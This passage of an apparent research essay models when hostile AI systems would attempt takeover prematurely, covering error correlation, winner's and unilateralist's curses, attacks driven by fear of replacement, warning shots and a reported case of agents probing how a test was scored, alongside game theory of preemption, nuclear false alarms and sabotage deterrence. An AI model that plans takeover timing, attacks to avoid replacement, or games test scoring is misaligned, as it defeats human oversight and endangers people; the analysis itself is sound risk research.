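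A slower version gives the opposite result. Developers release the models over 50 years, while the time needed falls from 100 years to 1 and the standard deviation of their estimates falls from 10 years to 0.1. The first attack comes from a late model that is ready. The last model is ready around year 51, and one of the first models would attack before then only if its estimate were almost five standard deviations too low. When titotal cut the initial time needed from 100 years to 70, the first attack was premature again, because an estimate about two standard deviations too low was enough.

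A world where takeover is extremely hard at first and then quickly becomes easy is therefore more dangerous than one where it always looks fairly achievable. In the first world, even the overconfident early systems plan to wait for decades, and the capable ones overtake them. titotal considers the first world unlikely but possible.

As titotal acknowledges, the argument could also fail if a system went from harmless to unstoppable in a few days, because there would be little time for a premature attack. He thinks growth that fast is very unlikely. He also notes that it might begin only above some level of ability, in which case weaker systems could still attack and alert humans before any system reached that level.

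### What if they all make the same mistake?

The thousand systems in the model make independent errors, but real systems might not. Training an advanced AI system costs far more than running it, so a developer that has trained one will probably deploy many copies, which might all misjudge the strength of human defences in the same way. Competitors' systems might also share errors, since they may be built with similar methods and data.

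Suppose the errors have a correlation of 0.9, so that 90% of the variance comes from an error that all the systems share and 10% from errors specific to each system. The individual errors then have a standard deviation of 2 × √0.1, or about 0.63 years, and the first attack comes on average after 10 − 0.63 × 3.24, or about 8 years. Four systems with independent errors would give roughly the same average.

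The timing of the first attack varies widely around the average, because the shared error can go either way. The first attack comes at least four years early about 15% of the time and in year 10 or later about 14% of the time. Such late first attacks almost never happen when the errors are independent. Since the systems mostly agree, many would attack within a year or so of the first. Humans would face a wave of premature attacks if the shared estimate is too low, but if it is too high, the first attack may come from a fully prepared system, with hundreds of others about to follow.

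It is unclear whether the correlation would be that high. Copies of a model that do different jobs see different evidence, and further training for those jobs may change how they judge it. Errors that come from a copy's particular circumstances, such as a false belief about how closely its operators are watching, would also differ between copies.

### Could a careful system correct for this?

A well-calibrated system would know that its own estimate might be wrong. If it also had good evidence about how long takeovers take, it could combine the two. Suppose its prior is centred on 10 years, with a standard deviation of 2, and its own estimate of 3.5 years is equally reliable. Bayes' rule then gives the midpoint, about 6.8 years.

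If all 1,000 systems make this correction, their revised estimates scatter by 1 year instead of 2, but the first attack still comes on average in year 6.8, more than three years early. The first attacker has ignored a further clue, that nobody else has attacked yet. Economists call the same problem in auctions the winner's curse. When several companies bid for an oil field and none is sure how much oil it contains, the winner is usually the one that overestimated most, so a sensible bidder bids less.

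A system that understood the winner's curse would add a safety margin. If all 1,000 systems added 6.5 years to their original estimates, the first attack would come in year 10 on average. But a system has to know roughly how many other hostile systems there are and how much their estimates vary to choose the right margin. This could be hard to learn, because systems that are hiding from humans may also be hiding from each other.

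It also needs a sound prior, and no AI has ever taken over the world, so there is no record to base one on. A bad prior can make matters worse. If the systems started with the belief that takeovers take about 3 years, and gave it the same weight as their own estimates, the average system would attack after 6.5 years and the first after 3.3, which is slightly sooner than if none had made any correction.

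titotal grants that some systems might be cautious enough to wait until they were 99.999% certain of victory, but asks why all of them would be. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 systems add the full margin of 6.5 years and ten do not. The first attack then comes in about year 7, much as it would if those ten were the only systems. Caution greatly delays the first attack only if nearly every system is cautious.

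### The unilateralist's curse

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a similar problem, which they named the unilateralist's curse. Several well-meaning people separately judge the value of an action that any of them could take alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Even if they judge well on average, the action goes ahead if just one of them overestimates its value.

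Suppose the action's true value is −1, each person's estimate of that value has a standard deviation of 1, and anyone whose estimate is above zero will act. One person acts wrongly 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does is 58% with five people and 82% with ten.

Both the action here and the premature attack depend on the most optimistic member of a group. Well-meaning people can solve the problem by agreeing to act only if most of them are in favour, but hostile AIs with different goals may have no reason to respect such a vote, and holding one could expose them. titotal considers whether some might form a cartel to destroy reckless rivals before they alerted humans. He can't rule it out, but thinks that humans might detect a cartel and that its members would have a lot to gain from betraying it. Copies of a single model, with the same goal, might agree more easily.

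The curse can also affect people who plan to misuse AI. In another of titotal's examples, two groups want to use AI-controlled drones to seize a small country. One correctly thinks it needs ten years of training and tests, while the other believes the hype, attacks after one year and fails. The government then builds defences that also ruin the first group's plan. titotal expects the effect to be weaker here because there would be fewer plotters. With two plotters whose estimates vary as the AIs' did, the first attack would come after 8.9 years on average.

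### Gambles that look like errors

A failed attack doesn't prove that the attacker misjudged its chances. Suppose an AI values control of the world at 100 and cares about nothing else. Its developer will replace it tomorrow with a system that has different goals. The AI knows that an attack today has only a 1% chance of success, but it attacks because the expected value of attacking is 1 and that of waiting is 0. The attack will almost certainly fail and look foolish to humans, even though the AI judged its chances correctly.

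Kokotajlo found this the most plausible scenario for a failed takeover, though he gave something like it only about a 5% chance. titotal takes the idea further, to an AI that values success so highly that it would attack even if its chance of winning were one in a million. He doubts anything so fanatical will exist, but thinks weaker versions of the same motive might.

The risk of replacement matters even when it isn't immediate. A hostile AI that waits may lose its opportunity to attack because humans discover its plans, a rival AI destroys it, or the public demands a ban on AI. Suppose again that its probability of winning rises by 8 percentage points a year to 80% in year 10 and then stays there. If it also runs a fixed risk each year of losing the opportunity, its best plan is to attack when the probability of still having the opportunity, multiplied by the probability of winning at that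 point, is highest.

| Yearly risk of discovery or replacement | Best time to attack | Chance that the attack succeeds | Chance of surviving until then and winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Year 10 | 80% | 48% |
| 10% | Year 9.5 | 76% | 28% |
| 20% | Year 4.5 | 36% | 13% |
| 50% | Year 1.4 | 12% | 4% |

These attackers make no mistakes. At a yearly risk of 20%, a perfect player attacks less than halfway through its preparations and will probably lose. An observer who sees a failed attack therefore can't easily tell whether the attacker was overconfident or desperate. An AI might also attack early because it fears, perhaps wrongly, that humans are about to strike first.

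The table also shows how one attack could set off others. Suppose a system that faces a 10% yearly risk has reached year 3 and plans to wait until year 9.5. Another system then attacks and fails, humans start inspecting all their AIs, and the yearly risk rises to 50%. The first system has already passed the best time to attack at that risk, so it attacks at once, with a 24% chance of success. In a similar case imagined by titotal, humans catch a factory-building AI constructing a secret biological laboratory, and several dozen seemingly well-behaved AIs go rogue as soon as the news breaks.

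Errors and gambles call for different responses. If hostile AI systems attack early because they overrate themselves, teaching them to judge their abilities better would reduce failed attacks, but they would then wait until they could win. If they attack because they expect to be replaced, humans could give them a better outcome if they wait. For example, a developer could promise to store an old model instead of deleting it. If the AI in the first example valued being stored at 5, it would no longer attack for a 1% chance of 100. But it would have to believe the promise, which is Fearon's commitment problem again.

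### Would anyone heed a failed attack?

According to titotal, an early attack is valuable as a warning shot, a failed attempt that alerts people to the danger without destroying them. Kokotajlo defines a warning shot as an event that makes a substantial fraction of the people who matter, such as governments and AI researchers, much more worried about existential risk from AI. By his standard, a failed attack would count only if it changed the minds of more than half of those who had been sceptical.

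In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would give no warning, because an AI capable of killing everyone would not make the kind of clumsy mistake that lets humans shut it down at the last moment. They also do not expect the damage to grow in proportion to ability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to becoming human did not travel a tenth of the distance to the moon.

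This contradicts titotal less than it seems to. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a much weaker AI, like titotal's first attacker, might cause a disaster. They mainly doubt whether people would learn the right lesson from it. If a terrorist used an AI to make a bioweapon, AI companies might say that the solution was better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, the companies might say that a smarter AI would have noticed.

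Both sides appeal to history. titotal notes that the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people and changed airport security for decades, and that Chernobyl held back nuclear power despite a fairly low death toll. Yudkowsky and Soares cite COVID-19 in reply. Many experts thought a laboratory leak might have caused the pandemic, yet research that makes viruses more dangerous was still largely unrestricted in August 2025. They also argue that after 11 September the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. On this reading, people respond to a shock by carrying out plans they already have, so a warning would help only if they had prepared for it.

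*What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* argues that people may not recognise a warning when it comes, because the attempts that fail will be the incompetent ones, and these are easy to laugh at. This is a problem for the argument that there will be plenty of warnings before any real danger, which people sometimes base on the unilateralist's curse or on the many failures we should expect of weak models. The essay's example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in 2023. Sydney had no way to carry out its threats, so people treated them as a joke and Microsoft treated them as a bug to patch. Similarly, investigations of industrial accidents often find that staff had seen many near misses and concluded from each that the danger was small.

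This objection is strongest if the attacks are few and feeble. titotal agrees that a single clumsy attempt might lull people into a false sense of security, but finds it hard to believe that they would ignore a series of attacks, each stronger than the last. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to get used to attacks that escalate gradually. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* sensibly separates the question of whether a warning will occur from whether it will lead to effective action.

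An attack can also be alarming but provide little evidence about takeover. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how a test was scored.

Defeating every premature attack removes only the systems that underestimated how long they needed to prepare. Suppose that in titotal's basic model humans destroy each system that attacks before year 10 but do nothing about the rest. About 500 systems survive, all of which overestimated the time they needed. They would attack after 11.6 years on average, and all would be ready. The early failures protect humans only if humans use the time to find the systems that are still waiting, or to make sure that ten years of preparation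 is no longer enough.

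## Misjudging whether the other side is about to strike

A side may also attack too early because it misjudges its opponent's readiness instead of its own. If it thinks the opponent is about to strike, it may strike first, even though it would prefer peace. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) gives the example of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

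A preemptive attack is one made in the belief that the other side is about to strike. Baliga and Sjöström distinguish it from a preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from growing stronger over time. Preemption makes sense only if striking first brings some advantage, or at least seems to.

### The preemption game

Suppose A and B must each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to wait or strike.

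| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A 10, B 10 | A −10, B 6 |
| A strikes | A 6, B −10 | A −4, B −4 |

Both sides prefer peace to any other outcome, including a successful surprise attack. Peace is an equilibrium, but so is war, because a side that expects a strike does better by striking too (−4) than by holding back (−10).

If A thinks B will strike with probability p, A's expected payoff is 10(1 − p) − 10p = 10 − 20p from waiting and 6(1 − p) − 4p = 6 − 10p from striking, so striking is better when p is above 0.4. The threshold is below 0.5 because waiting for a B that strikes lowers A's payoff by 6, while striking a B that would have waited lowers it by 4. A should therefore sometimes strike even when it thinks B will probably wait. If A correctly estimates a 45% chance that B will strike, 55% of A's strikes will hit an opponent that was not going to attack.

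### What an alarm is worth

A now has a warning system that sounds in 99% of real attacks and on 1% of quiet days. B has no such system, and attacks on one day in 1,000. Over 100,000 days, B attacks on about 100 days and the other 99,900 are quiet. The attacks set off about 99 alarms, and the quiet days produce about 999 false ones. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, so the probability that an alarm is real is about 0.09. That is far below 0.4, so A should wait when the alarm sounds.

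People often get this wrong by ignoring the prior, which is how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded (here, one in 1,000). If A makes this mistake, it reasons that the system is 99% reliable, so an attack is almost certainly under way, and it strikes.

Engineers then improve the system so that it sounds on only 0.1% of quiet days. There are now about 100 false alarms for every 99 real ones, so the chance that an alarm is real rises to about 50%.

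| | False alarms on 1% of quiet days | False alarms on 0.1% of quiet days |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an alarm is real | 9% | 50% |
| A reasons correctly | Waits | Strikes, wrongly half the time |
| A ignores the prior | Strikes, wrongly 91% of the time | Strikes, wrongly half the time |

With the old system, A never attacks a peaceful opponent if it reasons correctly, so training it to use the prior would prevent mistaken strikes. With the new system, A attacks a peaceful opponent about 100 times in 100,000 days even when it calculates correctly, because its information is sometimes wrong.

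The new system is still good for A. When an alarm sounds, striking is worth about 1 to A and waiting about 0. But A's decision to strike lowers B's payoff by about 15 per alarm on average. A government that considered only its own safety would therefore buy the better system, even though it makes the rival less safe.

The answer also changes in a crisis. If the chance of an attack on a given day rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100, an alarm from the old system is 50% likely to be real, and a careful A strikes. A second, independent sensor would help A tell real alarms from false ones. If A had two of the old systems and both sounded on an ordinary day, the chance of a real attack would be about 91%, and if only one sounded, the alarm would almost certainly be false.

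### Nuclear false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Someone had fed a training scenario into the live warning computers. The screens matched because they all drew on the same false data, so they were not independent evidence. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes, though fighter planes had already taken off.

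On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm. He doubted that the Americans would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, and ground radar didn't confirm the launch. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile exhaust.

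Petrov reasoned well when he doubted the alarm because it showed so few missiles. Suppose an alarm is 9% likely to be real, but only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would look like this one. The chance of a real attack then falls from 9% to about 0.2%. Even if the alarm had been 50% likely to be real, the chance would have fallen to about 2%.

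In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) tried to estimate how often such an alarm would end in war between the United States and Russia. They define inadvertent war as one side launching its missiles because it wrongly believes it is already under attack. In their model, false alarms arrive at random, and each has some chance of passing every stage of checking and causing the leaders to launch.

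American systems produced between 43 and 255 low-level alarms a year from 1977 to 1983. In three of those seven years, two alarms went on to the next stage, and in the other four none did. In the model, both countries normally wait for satellites and radar to agree before they consider launching, but in a crisis a report from one of them can be enough. This fits the calculation above, in which an alarm deserves more belief when an attack is more likely, but it also means the checks are weakest when leaders are most ready to believe an alarm.

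The preprint puts the average estimate at 2% a year and the median at 0.9%, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would launch only during a crisis, the average falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%, with an interval from 0.001% to 5%.

The range is wide because nobody has ever launched in response to a false alarm, so there is no record of how often leaders would. Barrett and colleagues start by treating every launch probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then update on the absence of launches. After ten serious alarms and no launch, for example, this method still gives an average chance of one in 12 that leaders would launch in response to the next one. They acknowledge that some of their inputs are probably too high, but also that the model omits many ways a war could start.

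History is some evidence against the top of the range. At a constant risk of 7% a year, the chance of getting through four decades without an inadvertent war would be only about 5%. But it would be 70% at a yearly risk of 0.9% and 99% at 0.02%, so the record is only weak evidence for choosing between these two lower rates.

The model is more useful for comparing remedies. Leaders may have almost half an hour to decide about a missile launched from the other continent, but practically no time if a submarine fires from close to the coast. If both countries kept their submarines far from each other's shores, and each could see that the other had done so, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. Officers would have more time to find out that an alarm is false, even though the sensors and the leaders' reasoning would be unchanged.

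### How alerts feed each other

Schelling initially found that fear could not multiply between two rational players. It seems natural that it would, since A's fear of B makes B afraid of what A's fear might lead to, which makes A more afraid.

In the preemption game, suppose everyone knows that B has a 20% chance of attacking by accident or out of madness, and A a 10% chance. Both figures are below the 40% threshold, so neither side has reason to strike first. Each can work out that the other will wait, so the risk of being attacked stays at 20% for A and 10% for B. If B's chance were 41%, A would strike, B would foresee this, and both would attack. Deliberate war is therefore either certain or ruled out, and fear of the other side's fear doesn't change the outcome.

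This result depends on both sides calculating and then acting decisively, but fear makes people more likely to shoot without deciding to. Suppose each side's chance of attacking is 5% plus half of the other's chance. Both chances settle at 10%, since 5% + 0.5 × 10% = 10%. If each side reacted more strongly, adding nine-tenths instead of half, both chances would settle at 50%.

Schelling pointed out that a calm government can react in much the same way through its warning system. It has to decide how much evidence to require before it treats a signal as an attack. If it requires less, it misses fewer real attacks but responds to more false alarms. If B becomes more likely to attack, even by mistake, A may lower its standard of evidence. A is then more likely to attack by mistake, which gives B a reason to lower its own standard. Both may end up in more danger than if neither had changed anything.

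A rise in one side's alert does not always raise the other's. If B is more likely to detect a strike, a mistaken strike by A is more likely to end in open war, where A gets −4 instead of 6, so A has a reason to be more careful.

In Schelling's model, two sides that were equally likely to attack on purpose and had to have identical warning systems would prefer to have none. But an agreement to require more evidence before attacking would be hard to enforce, because neither side can observe how long the other's officers would wait to be sure. He therefore favoured changes that both sides could see, such as forces less suited to surprise attack. A rich country might also pay to improve its rival's warning system, though Schelling noted that some improvements could lead a side to accept more false alarms.

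The NATO exercise Able Archer, in November 1983, shows that an alert can be hard to interpret. It rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, weeks after Petrov's false alarm and while Soviet intelligence officers had orders to look for signs of a surprise attack. Such an exercise is weak evidence of a coming attack, because armies hold exercises far more often than they go to war, but an attacker might use one as cover.

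How frightened Soviet leaders were is disputed. Some Soviet aircraft in East Germany and Poland went on alert, and an official American review in 1990 concluded that the exercise might have brought the two countries dangerously close to war. But some historians who have since studied Soviet bloc records find little sign that leaders in Moscow expected an attack, and argue that later accounts exaggerated the danger. Either way, the Soviet alert did not set off an American one, because Leonard Perroots, an air force intelligence officer, noticed the unusual Soviet activity and advised against raising the American alert level in reply.

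### When slight uncertainty changes whether weapons deter

Schelling's players know exactly how likely the other side is to attack without good reason. They also know each other's payoffs, so they know how much fear would make the other side strike. When players don't know each other's payoffs, fear can multiply even if both sides are calm and rational. Baliga and Sjöström describe a cascade in which a few sides that would attack in any case frighten the most nervous of the peaceful ones, which then frighten the rest.

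Suppose 10% of the rivals a side might face would attack no matter what. The other 90% prefer peace but would strike if they thought the chance of being attacked was high enough. Their thresholds are spread evenly between 5% and 50%, and nobody can tell which kind of rival they face. The chance of an attack is at least 10%, so every side with a threshold below 10% strikes. That raises the share that strikes to 20%, so every side with a threshold below 20% strikes too. The share then rises to 40%, then 80%, and finally to everyone. If the lowest threshold were 20% instead of 5%, the cascade would never start.

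In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2010) show that this kind of uncertainty can change how weapons affect peace. They separate the predatory motive for attacking, which is what a side gains by attacking a peaceful opponent, from the preemptive motive, which is what it gains by not being caught unprepared. More weapons always help keep the peace when the sides have complete information, but when they have different information about their situation, peace can become harder to sustain and then easier as weapons accumulate, or the reverse.

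A simplified example shows how this could happen. Peace is worth 10 to each side in every row, and the second row is the preemption game described earlier.

| Weapons | Strike a side that waits | Wait and suffer a strike | Both strike | Chance of attack above which striking pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 8 | −2 | −1 | 67% |
| Moderate | 6 | −10 | −4 | 40% |
| Many | −5 | −20 | −18 | 88% |

With complete information, peace is an equilibrium in every row, and each increase in weapons reduces the temptation to attack a peaceful opponent. A government that considered only this predatory motive would conclude that more weapons are always safer.

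Now suppose that each side has a slightly different estimate of the payoffs and strikes if conditions look worse than some cut-off. A side whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off cannot tell whether its rival's estimate is slightly better or slightly worse, so it puts the chance of an attack at about 50%. If conditions could also be so bad that a side would strike whatever its rival did, the cascade begins there and continues until a 50% chance of attack no longer justifies striking.

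Peace then survives only in the rows where the last figure is above 50%, which are those with few or many weapons. A moderate number of weapons leads to war because they make waiting for an attack much worse but do too little harm to the attacker. This happens even when the uncertainty is very small, as long as neither side can be sure how the situation looks to the other.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel also find that unequal military strength can help keep the peace under this kind of uncertainty. One possible reason is that a much stronger side has less to fear from a surprise attack, so it has less reason to strike first, and the weaker side knows this. The prospect of outside peacekeepers may also improve both sides' incentives.

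### When the list of players is incomplete

All these games have two players who know about each other. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, asks how the possibility of other, unknown players affects the case for preemption. He starts from the dark forest argument, named after a novel by Liu Cixin, which holds that a civilisation should destroy any other it detects. Ten of the 16 earlier treatments of this problem that he examined assume that all the players are known.

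In his model, an agent that wants to survive as long as possible has found another agent nearby. The first agent can strike the second, collaborate with it, or do neither. A third agent that the first has not detected might attack the first, help it, or attack the second, and its choice might depend on what the first agent does.

In his example most favourable to striking, the neighbour is known to be an aggressor that will attack in every later period, and each attack succeeds 99% of the time. A strike destroys the neighbour 90% of the time, and the agent has a 90% chance of surviving each period if nobody attacks it. If no one else is around, the agent should clearly strike, because over three periods it can expect to be alive at the start of 2.63 of them if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing.

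But suppose an unseen agent is about to destroy the aggressor anyway. It will then protect the first agent if that agent has done nothing, and attack it if it has struck. Doing nothing is then worth up to 2.8 periods, and striking as little as 1.9. Striking gains 0.72 periods if no unseen agent acts and can lose 0.9 if one does, so it is certain to be the better choice only if the chance of such an agent acting is at most 0.72/(0.72 + 0.9), or about 44.5%. Dam proves that this limit is below one half for every course of action, including restraint. For striking the aggressor, the limit falls to 39.8% with six later periods and 3.9% with 200.

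These are limits on what an agent can conclude if it assumes nothing about the unseen agents, not estimates of when striking is a mistake. Most agents would have some reason to doubt that a stranger would almost certainly reward restraint and punish attack. The 3.9% figure also depends on strangers who help, and it rises to 47.4% if they can only do harm. An agent could also be more confident if it knew that nobody else was near enough to respond quickly. With six later periods, the limit rises from 39.8% to 76.8% if no reply can arrive before the fifth.

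Dam also shows that striking can protect an agent by accident. In one case, a strike reveals the agent to a weak enemy, which attacks it at once with a 10% chance of success. This makes the agent slightly less likely to have survived by the time a strong enemy could attack it, which is just enough to make the strong enemy use its only attack elsewhere. On average, the agent survives for 4.87 of seven periods if it strikes and only 1.97 if it does nothing. Dam therefore recommends neither striking nor restraint, but his result undermines arguments that a strike must be right because of what the known opponent will do.

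### Threats to sabotage AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction by analogy with mutually assured destruction. If one state tried to gain permanent dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project, for fear that it would succeed or that the state would lose control of its AI. The rivals might begin with spying and hidden sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI superpowers are already in this position, because large data centres are hard to protect.

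Most of this sabotage would be preventive, meant to stop a rival from pulling ahead. But a state that expected to be sabotaged might strike first to protect its own project. The preemption game then applies, with "strike" meaning sabotage.

Unlike a nuclear first strike, sabotaging a data centre need not destroy the victim's ability to hit back, since its hackers and missiles may be elsewhere. If going second had a payoff of −5 instead of −10, the chance of an attack that would justify striking first would rise from 40% to 80%. This threshold would be lower again if the project had already produced AI that its owner needed for its own attacks or defence.

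A state may also struggle to tell whether a rival has attacked it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the results of training an AI are hard to predict even when nothing goes wrong, which makes sabotage easier to hide. This unpredictability also makes false alarms likely. Suppose a rival sabotages a project in one month out of 100, sabotage ruins the training run 80% of the time, and 10% of runs fail each month for ordinary reasons. After a failure, the chance that sabotage occurred is about 7%. If tension had already raised the monthly chance of sabotage to 10%, that chance after a failure would be about 47%. A state that retaliates when the chance is above 40% would then do so, while one with a threshold of 80% would wait.

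The opposite error, mistaking real sabotage for bad luck, weakens deterrence because the state learns nothing about its rival's willingness to use force. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore argue that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, and that states should agree in advance on what each step of escalation means. But a state could spoil its methods of hidden sabotage by revealing them, just as Japan might have spoiled its war plan by revealing it in 1904.

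Rivals must also judge how dangerous the project itself is. A state can expect sabotage if *any* rival thinks its project is an unacceptable risk, so the most alarmed rival decides whether sabotage happens, as in the unilateralist's curse. With five rivals, each with an independent 5% chance of wrongly condemning a harmless project, there is a 23% chance that at least one does. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that rumours alone could cause alarm, for example if a state seemed to be fortifying its data centres. Rendall and colleagues add that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

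Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could check a project without revealing its secrets. Inspections could show that a data centre was only running consumer services. They would help less in explaining why a training run failed, because even its owner, with full access, may not know the cause.

Better detection of sabotage could start a conflict, for the same reason as the improved warning system. In the ordinary month above, a state with a threshold of 40% does not retaliate after a failure, because sabotage is only 7% likely. Suppose its engineers learn to recognise nine out of ten ordinary failures and never mistake sabotage for an ordinary failure. When they can't explain a failure, the chance of sabotage is about 45%, so the state retaliates, and it is wrong more than half the time. If they could recognise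 99 out of 100 ordinary failures, the chance would be 89%, and about one retaliation in nine would still hit a rival that had done nothing.

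## Random error in choosing

A government may calculate correctly that an alarm is only 9% likely to be real, decide to wait, and attack anyway because an officer passes on the wrong order. Game theorists have two main models of such errors in choice. Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand model treats them as vanishingly rare, and theorists use it to rule out equilibria that depend on players never making mistakes. Quantal response models treat errors as a lasting part of behaviour, but assume that players make an error less often the more it lowers their expected payoff.

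### The trembling hand

Suppose A can attack B or hold back, and B must plan whether to resist an attack or concede.

| | B plans to resist | B plans to concede |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 0 |
| A attacks | A −10, B −10 | A 5, B −5 |

"A holds back, B resists" is an equilibrium. Attacking would lower A's payoff from 0 to −10, and B has no reason to change a plan it never carries out. But if A attacks by accident once in 1,000 times, B loses 0.01 on average by planning to resist and only 0.005 by planning to concede. So however rare the accidents are, B should plan to concede, and A should then attack on purpose.

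Selten turned this reasoning into a general test in 1975. He altered the game so that every player must play every action with at least a tiny probability. An equilibrium of the original game is trembling-hand perfect if some sequence of equilibria of the altered game approaches it as these minimum probabilities shrink to zero. In the example, only "A attacks, B concedes" passes. The possibility of error removes the peaceful equilibrium without causing a war, because B gives in. B could restore deterrence by binding itself to resist, but that would change the game.

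Many equilibria pass the test. In the preemption game, peace and war both pass, because each side would lose by switching even if the other made a few mistakes. All three equilibria of Chicken also pass. We also can't use the test to estimate how often errors cause wars, since it assumes that the error rate goes to zero.

### Quantal response

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium in 1995 to describe errors that persist. In its most common version, the logit version, a player chooses action *a* with probability

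P(a) = e<sup>λU(a)</sup> / Σ<sub>b</sub> e<sup>λU(b)</sup>

where U(a) is the expected payoff from *a* and the sum runs over all the player's actions. The parameter λ, called precision, measures how strongly choices follow payoffs. At λ = 0 the player chooses completely at random, and as λ grows the player approaches perfect play.

When a player has two actions, the probability of choosing the worse one depends only on the precision λ and the difference in expected payoff *d*, and equals 1/(1 + e<sup>λd</sup>). At a precision of 1, the player chooses the worse action about 27% of the time if *d* is 1 and about 0.7% of the time if *d* is 5. At a precision of 5, the player chooses it only about 0.7% of the time even if *d* is 1.

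The effect of a given precision λ depends on the units of the payoffs. Salib and Goldstein's game between humans and an AGI has payoffs in the thousands, so a precision of 1 would make mistakes practically impossible. If we multiply every payoff by 1,000, we have to divide λ by 1,000 to get the same behaviour.

Quantal response differs from misperception because, in equilibrium, each player knows how often the others choose each action, mistakes included, and responds to those actual frequencies.

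McKelvey and Palfrey suggested that the randomness may arise because a player miscalculates the value of an action, or because it has motives that the researcher can't see. In the second case, the player makes no mistakes, and its choices only look random to the researcher.

### Noise in a game of Chicken

In one version of Chicken, each side gets 3 if both yield. If only one side fights, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. If both fight, each gets −10.

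If B fights with probability *q*, A expects 3 − q from yielding and 4 − 14q from fighting. These are equal when q is 1/13, so in the symmetric equilibrium under perfect play, each side fights with probability 1/13. Both fight with probability 1/169, or about 0.6%. In the symmetric logit equilibrium, q solves

q = 1/(1 + e<sup>−λ(1 − 13q)</sup>)

The table shows numerical solutions.

| Precision | Each side fights | War | One side fights | Both yield |
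|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect play | 7.7% | 0.6% | 14% | 85% |
| 20 | 8.6% | 0.7% | 16% | 84% |
| 5 | 10.9% | 1.2% | 19% | 79% |
| 1 | 18.9% | 3.6% | 31% | 66% |
| 0.1 | 39.7% | 16% | 48% | 36% |
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Noise makes war more likely, and it would raise the risk far more if the two sides didn't expect it. At a precision of 1, A knows that B fights 19% of the time, which makes fighting worth about 1.5 less to A than yielding. If each side instead thought that the other fought only 1/13 of the time, it would be indifferent between fighting and yielding and would fight half the time, so the chance of war would be 25%.

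A shared understanding of who should yield matters more here than precision. If both sides expect A to fight and B to yield, perfect players never go to war. With the same expectations and a precision of 1, A fights about 73% of the time and B only about 0.02% of the time, so the chance of war is about one in 6,700. Two very precise players with no such understanding are much more likely to go to war.

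A noisy player may lose little by its own mistakes. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) proves that the expected payoff a player loses through quantal response has an upper limit, which falls as precision rises. But this limit does not apply to the harm done to other players. In the symmetric equilibrium at a precision of 1, A's fighting lowers A's average payoff by about 0.28 and B's by about 0.65, compared with A always yielding.

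### When noise prevents war

Suppose that attacking always pays 1 more than holding back, whatever the other side does. Players who never make errors always attack. At a precision of 1, each side attacks 73% of the time, so both attack 53% of the time, only one attacks 39% of the time, and neither does 7% of the time.

Noise therefore makes mutual war much less likely in this game, although at least one side still attacks 93% of the time. Noise can also make both sides better off. In Salib and Goldstein's basic game, players who choose without error get 1,000 each. With a precision of 0.001, each side attacks about 77% of the time and gets about 1,630 on average.

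In both games, noise moves players' choices closer to 50/50, so it causes more wars between players who would otherwise rarely fight and fewer between players who would otherwise always fight.

Conflict can rise suddenly as precision falls. In the preemption game from the previous section, both sides prefer peace but should strike if they think the other is more than 40% likely to strike. At a precision of 1, the game has a fairly peaceful logit equilibrium in which each side strikes 2% of the time. This rises to 14% at a precision of 0.7. At 0.6, no peaceful equilibrium exists, and each side strikes 97% of the time.

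The jump occurs because each side responds to the other's mistakes. At a precision of 0.6, a side would strike about 8% of the time even if it were certain that the other would wait. That makes waiting more dangerous for the other side, which then strikes more often, and this in turn makes waiting more dangerous for the first side. Fear can multiply in this way between players who make some random errors and know it, although Schelling found that it could not between players who knew each other's payoffs and always acted decisively.

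Noise also affects how severe a threat should be. In the earlier deterrence example, where retaliation lowers each side's payoff by either 100 or 20, which threat is better for the defender depends on the challenger's precision.

| Challenger's precision | Attacks under the larger threat | Defender's average loss | Attacks under the smaller threat | Defender's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
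| 0.03 | 5% | 4.7 | 35% | 7.1 |
| 0.01 | 27% | 26.9 | 45% | 9.0 |

The larger threat is better only if the precision is above about 0.025, so a defender that faces a very error-prone challenger should prefer the milder response.

### Quantal response and real crises

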